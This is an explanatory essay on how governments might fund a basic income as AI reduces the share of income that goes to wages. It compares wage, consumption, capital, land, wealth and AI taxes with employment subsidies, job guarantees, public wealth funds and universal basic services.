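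Social Security offers much larger savings. If the government counted the first $1,000 of each monthly pension as the basic income, it would save up to $800 billion a year. Pensioners would receive the same amount as now, but they would also pay the new tax. Paying a full basic income on top of pensions would avoid this, but the government would have to cover the full gross cost.

### A tax system that leans on wages

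Federal revenue was about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Payroll taxes, which fall on earnings, supplied about a third of it, and individual income tax about half. The official accounts don't separate the income tax on wages from the tax on dividends, pensions and other income. Wages are roughly two-thirds of the income reported on tax returns, so taxes on work supply an estimated two-thirds of federal revenue. Corporate income tax supplied about 9%.

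A government that took 30% of pay and 15% of capital income would collect 24% of GDP if the labour share were 60%, 22.5% if it were 50%, and less than 16% if it were 5%. On Imas's assumptions, with owners paying, restoring consumer spending after the fall from 60% to 50% would take a basic income of about 11% of GDP, so the government would need more revenue while collecting less.

Growth can hide this problem. If output rose by half while the labour share fell to 40%, the government would collect only 21% of GDP, but that would be about 30% more money than before. A fixed payment would be easier to afford, but a payment that kept pace with GDP or with lost wages would not.

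Raising taxes on the remaining wages would work only for a time. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour can raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people change their hours when their take-home pay changes. With ε at 0.5, a common assumption, the formula gives these limits:

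| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue, % of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

American governments at all levels collect about 25% of GDP. If the labour share fell below about 29%, even the highest-yielding tax on wages could not replace that revenue. Funding the basic income as well raises the threshold to about 43%. Real governments would hit political limits long before they reached the tax rate that raises the most revenue.

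### Daruich and Fernández's simulation

*Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024) is the best-known simulation of a basic income funded by taxes on work. Its model follows families across generations. Parents spend money on their children's skills and give them some savings, and the children then decide whether to go to college, how much to work and how much to save. Every adult receives $8,000 a year in 2000 prices, or about $1,000 a month in 2020 prices. This costs 18% of GDP at first, and a higher tax on labour income pays for it.

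The tax rate on an extra dollar of pay rises by about 29 percentage points at once and by another 6 over time. The eventual changes, compared with the same economy without a basic income, are:

| Outcome | Long-run change |
|---|---|
| GDP | −19.9% |
| Capital stock | −26.9% |
| Hours worked, high-school workers | −23.4% |
| Hours worked, college workers | −16.7% |
| Parents' spending on children's skills | −11.5% |
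| Inequality of income after tax (variance of its logarithm) | −50.5% |

People who are adults when the basic income begins lose on average the equivalent of 6% of their consumption. Someone who could choose which economy to be born into would give up 22% of consumption to live in the one without the basic income. About a quarter of adults would favour the policy, and the least skilled quarter gain from it on average.

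Later generations lose more because the damage accumulates. Higher taxes on pay make skills less rewarding, so parents spend less on their children's skills. People also save less, because a guaranteed income reduces their need for emergency savings and higher taxes leave them with less to save. When Daruich and Fernández held children's skills fixed, the long-run loss fell from 22% to about 13%. When they instead held the capital stock and interest rate fixed, it fell to about 4%, and adults alive at the start gained. A country that could borrow cheaply from abroad would be closer to this second case.

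The results also depend on which tax funds the basic income. When a consumption tax funded the same payment, every generation gained on average, but Daruich and Fernández attribute the gains to relying less on taxes on work, not to the basic income.

Most of these losses depend on labour staying scarce. If machines could do nearly every job, shorter hours and weaker skills would matter much less for output, though there would also be few wages left to tax. The fall in capital would remain a serious problem, since an automated economy needs machines even more. If demand were too weak, however, lower saving would help at first. The model leaves out this effect because demand never falls short in it.

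Daruich and Fernández tested a version of automation by raising the risk of being out of work. With this higher risk, current adults lost less from a basic income and later generations lost more. But the test didn't include machines that produce more, so we can learn little from it about an economy where output is booming. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested that a basic income might be useful as a temporary policy for people whose skills had become obsolete, alongside better education for the young.

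### Other things to tax

Governments can tax spending, profits, land, wealth or the use of AI instead of wages. The rough calculation below shows the additional tax rate needed on each base to pay for $1,000 a month per adult today, if nobody changed their behaviour.

| Tax base | Size, % of GDP | Rate needed | As wages shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 51 | 20% | Shrinks |
| Consumer spending | 68 | 15% | Lasts if owners spend |
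| Capital income after depreciation | about 20 | about 50% | Grows |
| Land and natural resources | under 5 | over 200% | Might grow |
| Wealth of the richest 1% | about 180 | 6% a year | Grows |

**Consumption.** Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on consumption to become the main tax as wages decline. A permanent 25% tax on what people buy works like a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth, because it reduces what both wages and wealth can buy. It doesn't discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whether they spend their money now or in ten years. Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, and funding the basic income as well would raise that to about 53%. At such rates people would evade the tax or do more for themselves, for example by washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher.

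Consumption taxes collect little from the owners whose saving might weaken consumer demand, because those owners spend little of their income. At a rate of 25%, an owner with a $1 million income who spends $200,000, including the tax, pays $40,000, or 4% of income. A worker with a $50,000 income who spends $45,000 pays $9,000, or 18%. A $12,000 basic income would still leave the worker ahead. But the tax raises prices, so recipients pay for part of their own basic income. With the 15% tax in the table, $12,000 would buy about what $10,400 buys now.

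A tax on profits and capital income falls mainly on owners, though some of it can reach workers later if firms invest less. Whether firms invest less depends on the kind of profit. If savers insist on earning 4% and a machine earns 5%, a 30% tax leaves them 3.5%, so nobody builds the machine. A firm that earns 15% because it has no competitors would still invest after paying the same tax. Economists call the minimum return an investment needs the normal return, and anything above it a rent. Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily and mostly leave the normal return alone while people remain the main consumers.

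Tax officials can't easily tell normal returns from excess returns. One successful AI company may look very profitable because the figures leave out the ten that failed. The argument against taxing normal returns also depends on people being able to borrow freely, which many displaced workers can't. And in Korinek and Lockwood's own model, if governments can't raise consumption taxes far enough, some tax on normal returns is desirable as a way to redistribute income.

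Capital income net of depreciation is the tax base best suited to an automated economy, which is why Growiec and colleagues favour it. If capital received 95% of GDP and depreciation took 25%, a tax of about 15% on the remaining 70% would fund a basic income worth 10% of GDP.

**Land and other scarce resources.** Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, and owners can't move it abroad. If a plot earns $10,000 a year in rent, buyers who want a 5% return will pay $200,000 for it. A 50% tax on the rent cuts that price to $100,000, so the current owner bears the whole cost of the tax, while later buyers are compensated by the lower price. In practice, it is hard to value land separately from the building on it. Taxes on radio frequencies, satellite orbits and mineral deposits work in a similar way, although taxing mineral deposits too heavily discourages people from looking for more.

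Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, so even a 100% tax on that share would pay for less than half of the basic income. The share could rise if land and energy became the main limits on an automated economy, as Barnett expects.

**Wealth.** A 2% annual tax on an asset that earns 5% takes 40% of the return, and it takes the same amount in a year when the asset earns nothing. American households in the top 1% own about $55 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve. A 6% annual tax on that wealth would probably take more than the assets earn after inflation, so the tax base would shrink. Owners would also have a strong reason to invest less, hide assets or leave the country.

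*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* uses European evidence to model these reactions, with about 2% of household wealth moving abroad for each percentage point of tax. In the model, a 1% wealth tax still removes most wealth inequality, and higher rates reduce it little further. But the model assumes that the state takes shares at their book value without lowering their price, so the results are an upper limit on what a real tax would do.

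**Automation and AI use.** A tax on automation might correct firms' incentive to replace too many workers, but that is a separate aim from raising money. The proposals in American politics would raise very little money. Dario Amodei has suggested a tax of about 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models. Even if that revenue reached $500 billion a year, the tax would raise $15 billion, or about $55 a year per adult.

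Several American politicians and business people would instead tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process and that providers charge for. Token prices fall quickly, by roughly 200-fold a year on one estimate that *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10, but if the price fell 200-fold, to 5 cents, the tax would be 20 times the price. Providers could also redefine a token to reduce their tax. A tax on a percentage of revenue avoids both problems.

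Korinek and Lockwood support taxing AI services that households buy, as a kind of consumption tax, but not the AI that firms use to make other things. A tax on business use would make useful production more expensive. Taxes on computers and robots have the same drawback as long as people own and consume most of what the economy produces.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, come to hold most of the capital and reinvest almost everything. Taxes on wages and consumption would then raise little. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest case, the best annual tax is about 4% of the capital, which is the rate at which people discount the future. On a capital stock of $100 trillion, that would raise $4 trillion a year, more than the basic income costs.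 This assumes the government could still collect the tax from such owners.

Economists disagree about which part of the AI industry would earn the lasting profits. Growiec and colleagues think software will become plentiful and the machines that run it will be scarce, so a token tax would eventually raise almost nothing while a tax on equipment would keep raising money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes the reverse, that anyone can buy chips and robots while the companies that own the best models charge a lasting premium. Governments don't need to settle this now if they tax high profits wherever they appear.

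### Capital that can leave

Capital taxes are hardest to collect from owners who can move. If a robot factory earns 6%, a 30% tax in one country leaves 4.2% and a 10% tax in another leaves 5.4%, so new factories go to the second. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a basic income funded by capital taxes would probably need international coordination. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits, but in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. Countries can still act alone by taxing what stays in the country, such as land and local customers.

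The problem is worse for countries that use AI but own little of it. Suppose a British firm spends £40,000 a year on an employee, and about a third of that, £13,300, goes to the government in tax. The firm replaces her with an AI service that costs £30,000 a year from an American company. Its profit rises by £10,000, on which it pays £2,500 in corporation tax at 25%. If competitors do the same and prices fall, the extra profit and the tax on it may disappear.

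*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models Britain in this position. Foreign AI companies charge British firms fees well above their costs, and these excess profits, about 13% of British output each year, leave the country. Firms deduct the fees from their taxable profit, so corporation tax collects almost none of the money. The model compares other taxes:

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Share of British capital that foreigners end up owning |
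|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI companies' British revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and revenue levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

The last column matters because the AI companies use their profits to buy British assets, so a growing share of other British profits also goes abroad. At Britain's present GDP per person of roughly £43,000, revenue equal to 5.2% of output would pay everyone about £190 a month.

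The 13% figure is an assumption about a mature industry, based on evidence on profit margins in other sectors. In mid-2026 the leading AI companies were still losing money. In the model, companies can't avoid the British levy by moving servers abroad, but they can by recording the income in a low-tax country. In one version, that reduces revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. If AI companies also offered less in Britain in response to the taxes, output could be about a fifth lower.

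Foreign governments can push back too. The United States treats digital taxes as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs over them. Canada repealed its digital tax and India dropped a similar levy. Britain has kept a 2% tax on some digital companies' revenue, but a 10% rate on AI would be far more provocative.

Competition would cause less diplomatic friction. If free AI models became as good as the paid ones, foreign companies could no longer charge a premium, and British firms would keep the savings or pass them on in lower prices. But the government would have almost no AI profits to tax, so competition would help customers more than people who had lost their wages.

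Any of these taxes would raise less per person in poorer countries. Where GDP is $2,500 per person, a basic income costing 10% of GDP pays everybody about $21 a month, close to what GiveDirectly's foreign donors already give adults in some Kenyan villages. If foreign AI replaced call centres and other work that such a country sells abroad, its government would lose the tax on those wages and could not make it up by taxing the AI's customers, who would be abroad.

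## Other ways of getting income to consumers

A government that can raise the money for a basic income could instead subsidise wages, hire people, buy shares on citizens' behalf or provide more free services. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) recommended using government budgets rather than interest rates to address a shortage of demand caused by lost work, but this leaves open which programme to fund. The main options differ in who gets the money and whether it would keep coming if people's work lost most of its market value.

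| Policy | Who receives the money | Does it depend on a job? | Does it sustain spending? | If human labour loses most of its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment subsidy | Workers, through employers | Yes | Yes, while firms still hire | The state ends up paying nearly the whole wage |
| Public job guarantee | Anyone who takes a public job | Yes, but the state supplies it | Yes, most of all in recessions | Lasts as long as taxpayers fund it |
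| Shorter hours | More workers, sharing the same pay | Yes | A little | Little help |
| Public wealth fund | Every citizen | No | Only once the fund is large | Payments rise with profits |
| Personal shareholdings | Each shareholder | No | Through dividends, or sales if the law allows them | Payments rise with profits |
| Free public services | Whoever uses them | No | Yes, partly through public hiring | Last as long as taxpayers fund them |
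| Basic income | Everyone | No | Yes, if the people who pay for it are savers | Lasts as long as taxpayers fund it |

### Subsidising employers

An employment subsidy is a government payment or labour tax cut that lowers what a firm pays to employ someone. If a clerk earns $1,000 a week and the government pays 5% of it, she costs her employer $950. In the slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe, workers' share of output drops from 60% to 57%. A 5% subsidy would bring it back to 60%, at a cost of 3% of output. In the illustration based on Imas's model, a basic income also had to move a net 3% of output from owners to workers.

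A subsidy also cuts firms' costs, which a basic income does not. Early in an automation boom, prices rise until labour is cheap enough for firms to hire everyone. Fornaro and Wolf show that a subsidy can make labour cheaper for firms without making workers poorer, so prices need not rise as much. The subsidy holds down price rises only in the year when it starts or increases.

With the values in the example, a subsidy of about 2% of pay would bring the slumping economy back to full employment without any cut in interest rates. Output would settle at about 107 instead of 93, and owners would pay only about 1.2% of output in tax. A real programme would be less effective, because the model assumes that workers spend every extra dollar, owners don't spend less when they pay the tax, and firms raise investment in step with sales.

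A subsidy's effect on investment depends on the state of the economy. In a slump, workers' extra spending gives firms a reason to invest. At full employment, the central bank has to raise interest rates to offset that spending, and investment falls. The United States in late 2026 was closer to full employment, so a large subsidy then would have left the country with somewhat less equipment.

Fornaro and Wolf suggest cutting labour taxes as a practical way to do this. A subsidy of 2% is equivalent to removing about a quarter of the 7.65% payroll tax that American employers pay. Most of that tax funds Social Security, so the government would have to replace the revenue. The result depends on taking it from people who save a lot.

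A subsidy of this size would not save many jobs from automation. The newly automated tasks in the example cost about 30% more when people do them, so the government would have to cover roughly a quarter of pay before firms gave those tasks back to workers. The subsidy would also go to jobs that already exist. If a firm has 100 employees on $50,000 each, a 2% subsidy costs $100,000 a year. If the firm then hires two more people, each new job has cost the government about $50,000, a full salary. Much of the money would still reach workers and support their spending, but employers may keep some of it.

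AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of recessions. A government could therefore get more from the same subsidy budget by keeping subsidies low in ordinary years and raising them when sales fall. The article also recommends wage insurance, which, like a subsidy, pays people only after they return to work.

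If the labour share fell to 5%, raising workers' share of income back to 60% would take a wage subsidy covering 92% of their pay, at a cost of 55% of output. The subsidy would then be close to a basic income paid only to people with jobs.

### Public jobs and shorter hours

Under a job guarantee, the government offers a paid job to anyone who wants one. The United States came closest in the 1930s, when the Works Progress Administration (WPA) employed more than three million people at its peak on roads, schools, parks and theatre productions. Congressman Greg Casar wants to tax AI use and spend the money on a mass employment programme. He warns in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that unemployment could reach Depression levels.

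A job guarantee replaces lost spending better than a flat payment does. In the earlier recession example, a steady basic income replaced none of the $24,000 monthly fall in pay. If the six people who had lost their jobs took public ones at $2,500 a month, the government would replace $15,000 of that loss without passing a new law.

A job guarantee would also cost less than a basic income. Suppose automation raised American unemployment from 4% to 10%, and the government hired about 10 million people to bring it back down. At $35,000 each, plus $10,000 for supervision and materials, the programme would cost $450 billion a year, or about 1.5% of GDP. Paying every adult $1,000 a month costs seven times as much before tax. But the guarantee would do little for someone who had moved from a $90,000 job to a $40,000 one. It would also attract people from private jobs that pay less than $35,000,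 which would raise wages in those jobs and make the programme bigger than planned.

Cutting everybody's hours needs much less public money. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours a week at $25 an hour, and machines take over a tenth of the work. The remaining 3,600 hours could employ 90 people full time or 100 people for 36 hours. Total pay falls from $100,000 to $90,000 a week either way, but shorter hours spread the loss, so everyone earns $900 instead of ten people earning nothing. Spending holds up a little better, because people who lose all their pay and can't borrow have to cut back the most.

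Workers usually want the same weekly pay for shorter hours. Keeping weekly pay the same raises the cost of an hour's work by 11% in this example and gives firms another reason to automate. France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982 and left most monthly pay unchanged. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz estimated that 2–4% of the affected workers lost their jobs as a result. Germany has had more success with temporary cuts. Its government pays part of the wages that workers lose when firms reduce hours in a slump, and about six million people received this support in April 2020. The scheme works when hours are likely to recover, which they might not after automation.

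### Sperling's case for full employment

Gene Sperling, whom Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a top economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, thinks governments should aim for full employment even if AI destroys many jobs. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that basic income, AI dividends and plans to give everyone shares undervalue work as a source of purpose and social contact. He adds that they fail to account for how full employment raises wages, use up money that could create jobs, and miss the chance to put people to work in areas such as care.

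He supports a safety net. According to Georgetown University's *Economic Dignity Lab*, which he directs, his plan combines job creation with an "Economic Dignity Floor" for all and help for workers who have to change jobs. He would also count extensive unpaid care as work that deserves tax relief or pay, so his scheme would cover some people outside the labour market.

Sperling relies heavily on the New Deal. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers told him that sending cheques could be much cheaper than running work camps, where the government also had to house, feed and supervise people. Roosevelt chose jobs anyway, to preserve people's self-respect as well as their incomes. Sperling notes that men who served in the Civilian Conservation Corps, one of the New Deal jobs programmes, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives.

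Social scientists have studied what work provides besides pay since the early 1930s, when Marie Jahoda and her colleagues went to Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Unemployed villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read. Jahoda later listed what a job gives people apart from money, including structure for the day, contact with others, a shared purpose and a place in society.

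Losing a job hurts people partly because they didn't choose it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. It identifies three things that affect how well people do without work: whether they chose to stop, whether they can find the other benefits of work elsewhere, such as in volunteering or hobbies, and whether local customs and public support make life without a job respectable.

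This weakens one of Sperling's arguments. He cites the poor health, divorces and early deaths that follow long-term unemployment, but most of the long-term unemployed lost their income and their place in the community against their will. Retirees with good pensions also stop working, and they often do well. They are an imperfect comparison, though, because most of them have friends of the same age who have also stopped working. Nobody knows how a 25-year-old would fare in a town where half the people that age had never had a job.

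In a trial that began in 2020, Austria's employment service offered a job to every resident of Marienthal who had been out of work for a year or more. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, economists at Oxford University, found that participants had higher incomes, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose. The employment service estimated that a job cost about as much as a year of unemployment. The programme was voluntary, had about a hundred participants, and ran while ordinary employers nearby were still hiring.

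Whether such jobs are worth their cost depends on what they produce and how much the workers value them. The public job above costs $35,000 in pay and $10,000 in other expenses. If the worker provides elderly people with care worth $20,000, the job costs the country a net $25,000, less than a $35,000 cheque would. If the work is useless, the extra $10,000 buys only the routine and company that the job provides. The government could learn how much people value these by letting them choose between the job and a somewhat smaller payment without work. Gulf states show the risk of skipping this test. They have long shared oil income with citizens partly through government salaries, and private employers there depend heavily on foreign workers.

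Sperling is right that low unemployment strengthens workers, since people who can easily find another job can ask for more money. But in late 2026 the American labour share was at a record low even though unemployment was only 4%, so income can shift to owners, which might weaken consumer demand, even at full employment. His argument that equal payments would use up the money for jobs is stronger if governments cannot raise much more revenue, and the limits on labour taxes that Korinek and Lockwood describe suggest they may not be able to.

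Sperling's political claim may be his strongest. He doubts that the public would accept a transfer payment in place of work, and he cites a poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

### How a public wealth fund works

If most income comes from machines, people could receive it by owning the machines. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a fund that the state can invest but not spend. The fund buys shares, bonds and property around the world, and now holds more than $80 billion, or about $110,000 for each resident. Each year the legislature can draw about 5% of the fund's average recent value, which it divides between public services and a dividend for residents. As noted earlier, the dividend has modest effects on work and spending. In 2025 each resident received $1,000, so most of the draw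 paid for services.

Running a fund also requires no estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed, because the fund's income rises when profits do. If the labour share fell by three percentage points and those points went to owners of capital, a fund that owned a tenth of the country's capital would collect a tenth of what workers had lost. The public would have to own all the capital to cover the whole loss.

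Building a fund large enough for a basic income would take decades. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, it would need $81 trillion to give every American adult $1,000 a month, about one and a half times the total wealth of the richest 1% of households. If the government invested 1% of GDP every year, earned 5% above inflation and paid nothing out at first, while the economy grew at 2%, the fund could pay each adult the equivalent of about $100 a month at today's income levels after 20 years, and about $290 after 40.

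A government could borrow to start with a bigger fund. If it borrowed $10 trillion at 2% above inflation and earned 5% above inflation on shares, it would make $300 billion a year after interest, or about $1,100 per adult. But it would lose $4 trillion if the stock market fell 40%, probably during a recession, when it most needed to borrow for other things.

Alaska avoided this problem because it had oil, as did Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. Imas says that such funds sustain demand without taxing profits or innovation in ways that slow growth. This applies to funds that already own their assets, but a country without such a windfall has to tax or borrow to buy them. In the Patel interview, Phil Trammell says that how to raise money and how to distribute it are separate decisions for governments. He would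 use a broad tax to buy shares instead of seizing part of a well-known AI company.

### Altman's proposal and AI dividends

Sam Altman proposed a faster method in a 2021 essay. Large American companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in new shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. An "American Equity Fund" would distribute both to every adult. Altman assumed that companies and land, then worth a combined $80 trillion or so, would double in value within ten years. A 2.5% tax on $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He expected the tax to reduce those values, so he estimated about $13,500 a year for each adult.

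Altman's fund could pay that much so soon because it would distribute each year's tax instead of waiting for investments to grow. It would therefore work more like a basic income funded by a wealth tax than like Alaska's fund. After ten years of new share issues, existing shareholders would own about 78% of each company. In *Beyond Redistribution*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of legal scholars, Liu finds the projected payment meagre for a plan that promises abundance.

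In *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, Mills (2025) proposes a tax on company shares that would be triggered by an index of job disruption. Congress could pass the law now, and companies would owe nothing unless large job losses occurred. The index would be open to dispute, because economists still disagree about whether AI or interest rates caused the fall in job postings in occupations exposed to AI, and a company facing a new tax would have good reason to dispute the cause of job losses.

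Other plans use "AI dividend" to mean a fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays out cash. For some time, such a fund would be too small to replace wages. If AI companies were worth $10 trillion and the public owned a tenth, a 4% payout would give each adult about $150 a year. The fund might also back the wrong companies. Patel asks what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an unknown robotics firm took over its business. A fund that owned part of every large company would avoid that risk, though it would gain less if AI companies did very well.

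AI companies support some of these ideas. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mainly recommends expanding unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10%. It reserves basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing for unprecedented job losses, where the company says it is less certain about the right answers. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says the central challenge in such an economy would be sharing the gains widely, not stimulating growth. Anthropic is therefore more worried about unequal consumption than about a shortage of buyers. It might have to pay for some of these schemes, but it would also benefit if they made the public more willing to accept AI.

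### Shares that people cannot sell

A government can give people their own shares instead of holding them in a fund, an idea its supporters call universal basic capital. Imas would not let people sell or trade their stakes, because he argues that some would sell due to bad choices, emergencies or scams and end up with neither wages nor capital. Russia's experience in the early 1990s gives some support to this worry. The government issued every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply or handed them to investment funds that collapsed.

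A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also reduce how much people could spend. Large American companies pay dividends of only a little over 1% of their share price and return much of the rest by buying back shares, which benefits people who sell. Someone with $100,000 of shares that they could never sell would get a little over $1,000 a year. A public fund can provide more spending money from the same wealth because it can also sell a few per cent of its holdings every year and pay out the proceeds. The ban would also stop a family from selling shares to pay for an operation. Imas accepts that the ban is somewhat paternalistic.

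He adds that wide share ownership would help with both of the dangers he studies, weak demand and scarce capital. Dividends would go to people who are likely to spend them, and the shares would provide savings that workers can no longer build up from wages.

### Services instead of cash

Under universal basic services, the government provides necessities free. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the idea to the Nordic welfare states, but with food and housing included. Researchers at University College London estimated in 2017 that a modest British version covering housing, food, local transport and internet access would cost about £42 billion a year, or 2.3% of GDP. This version would have offered free housing and meals only to people who needed them.

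When the government makes a service that people already pay for free, the effect on demand is much the same as giving them cash. A commuter who no longer spends $100 a month on bus fares can spend it in a restaurant. A new service adds to demand more directly, because the government spends the whole budget on staff and supplies, whereas a household might save part of a cheque. A new service can also provide jobs. A government that hired carers would be following much of Sperling's plan, and would still be providing care if machines later took over some of the work.

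Services can also avoid some of the inflation that cash causes. In the earlier example of a town with idle ovens and no empty flats, tenants with a basic income bid up rents. Using the money to build flats instead would ease the shortage, though only as fast as builders could work. Cash is better when people's needs differ and shops can meet them. Free childcare is worth nothing to a childless couple, and a public kitchen cannot easily cater for every taste.

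### The DeepMind Institute's comparison

In July 2026 two economists at Google DeepMind compared eleven of these and similar policies. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, used four criteria:

- agency and democratic empowerment
- welfare and resilience
- feasibility and implementation
- durability across different scenarios for AI

An essay now on the DeepMind Institute's website concludes that societies already have the tools to manage the transition, though some would be easier to put in place than others. Google DeepMind launched the institute in September, partly to explore how to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

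Google DeepMind also published a research paper with the same title. *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures in situations ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends phasing in "least regret" policies, centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Its automated evaluation, which used multiple agents, can apply the same criteria to every policy but cannot fill gaps in the evidence, such as how many people would stop working if a national payment were permanent.

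A negative income tax and a basic income can produce identical net transfers, so choosing the first does not mean rejecting the second. A negative income tax suits the durability criterion because it costs little if wages hold up and pays out more if they collapse. An employment subsidy is hard to justify once firms no longer need employees, and a wealth fund pays very little if workers are displaced within five years. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, also see value in policies that work across different AI scenarios.

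Imas gives a similar reason for combining policies. He told Patel that a negative income tax provides an income floor as soon as it becomes law, while universal basic capital could not help with something that happens in six months. But he worries about relying on that floor alone, because a later government could abolish it when people had no work to fall back on.

### Who could cut off the money

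Bakery workers can stop the ovens by staying at home, but people who live on a public payment have only their votes as leverage over whoever pays it. Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and welfare states may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers who could read, lived in cities and could strike. If machines did the work, that pressure on elites would disappear.

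One paper ranks the proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital. A basic income gives the least, since people can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate firms. A public fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. People with their own shares can vote them directly. As an extreme case, the paper describes giving each citizen a switch that could shut down some of the machines, much as a strike does now. It notes the dangers of putting such devices in critical infrastructure and uses the switch mainly to illustrate the principle.

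How well ownership protects people depends on the law. In 2016, Alaska's governor halved the dividend even though the fund was intact. A governor would find it harder to cut the income from personally owned shares, but a legislature could still tax it. Trammell and Ho also point out that rich countries already support many people whose work the market hardly values, including the elderly and the disabled, and that this could be sustained. Pensioners are a slightly comforting example, since today's workers expect to become pensioners and so have a selfish reason to keep the system going.

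Liu's main objection is that basic income treats automation as inevitable. She argues that managers choose which jobs to automate, and that supermarkets introduced self-checkout to cut labour costs by moving work to customers. If the state promises to compensate those who lose out, workers can only ask for a share of the gains afterwards, and firms may automate more aggressively. She accepts that the payments would reduce inequality and help displaced workers. But she would also strengthen unions and employee ownership, extend collective bargaining to whole industries, and direct public innovation money towards technology that makes workers more productive.

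Falk and Tsoukalas's model gives little support to her claim that basic income speeds up automation. In the model, a flat payment does not change how much each firm automates unless higher sales attract new competitors. The claim is more plausible politically, since voters with a secure income might object less to layoffs. Workers have sometimes influenced how employers use AI. In 2023, Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of it in scripts after a 148-day strike. They succeeded because the studios needed writers, so such bargaining would be weakest in the industries that had automated most.

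Advocates of basic income reply that a guaranteed floor strengthens workers' bargaining position. Widerquist has long called this the power to say no. Suppose a woman with no savings can take a job at $600 a week now, or find one at $700 after searching for four weeks. Without other income, she has to take the first job. With $250 a week she can wait, and the higher pay makes up for the lost wages in under six months. A floor would also help people on strike. The United Auto Workers paid its striking members $500 a week in 2023, and a basic income of $1,000 a month would raise that by nearly half without drawing on the union's funds.

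The evidence that a basic income strengthens workers' bargaining power is mixed. American recipients in OpenResearch's trial did not find better jobs, but farm wages rose in the Kenyan villages that received a basic income. One reason may be that every adult in a Kenyan village could afford to refuse bad pay at the same time, whereas the American recipients were a tiny part of the job market in Dallas and Chicago. If so, small trials would miss most of the effect on bargaining.

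The conditions on a payment also affect who has power. Santens (2026), in *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That*, attacks a proposal from the American Idea Foundation, a group that former House speaker Paul Ryan is promoting. He says its pilot schemes would control what people buy, impose rules on their behaviour and check on them weekly. Its backers want to move people from benefits into jobs. Santens argues that cash without conditions leaves recipients free to decide for themselves, although the government could still cut the amount.

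Basic income has both left-wing and libertarian supporters. Polychroniou (2026) makes a left-wing case for it in *Backing for UBI Is Growing*. He accepts that it won't solve every problem and that some versions are libertarian, but thinks a good version is worth fighting for. Liu describes libertarian plans that would replace the welfare state with a single payment. These plans would leave many poor families worse off, as the example of the single mother with two children showed, and with less to fall back on in a dispute with an employer.

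Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* doubts that AI companies can settle any of this with policy proposals, however generous, because people usually win social contracts from the powerful rather than being given them. If that is right, workers have the best chance of securing a basic income or a share of the capital while employers still need them, even though the case for either looks least urgent then.
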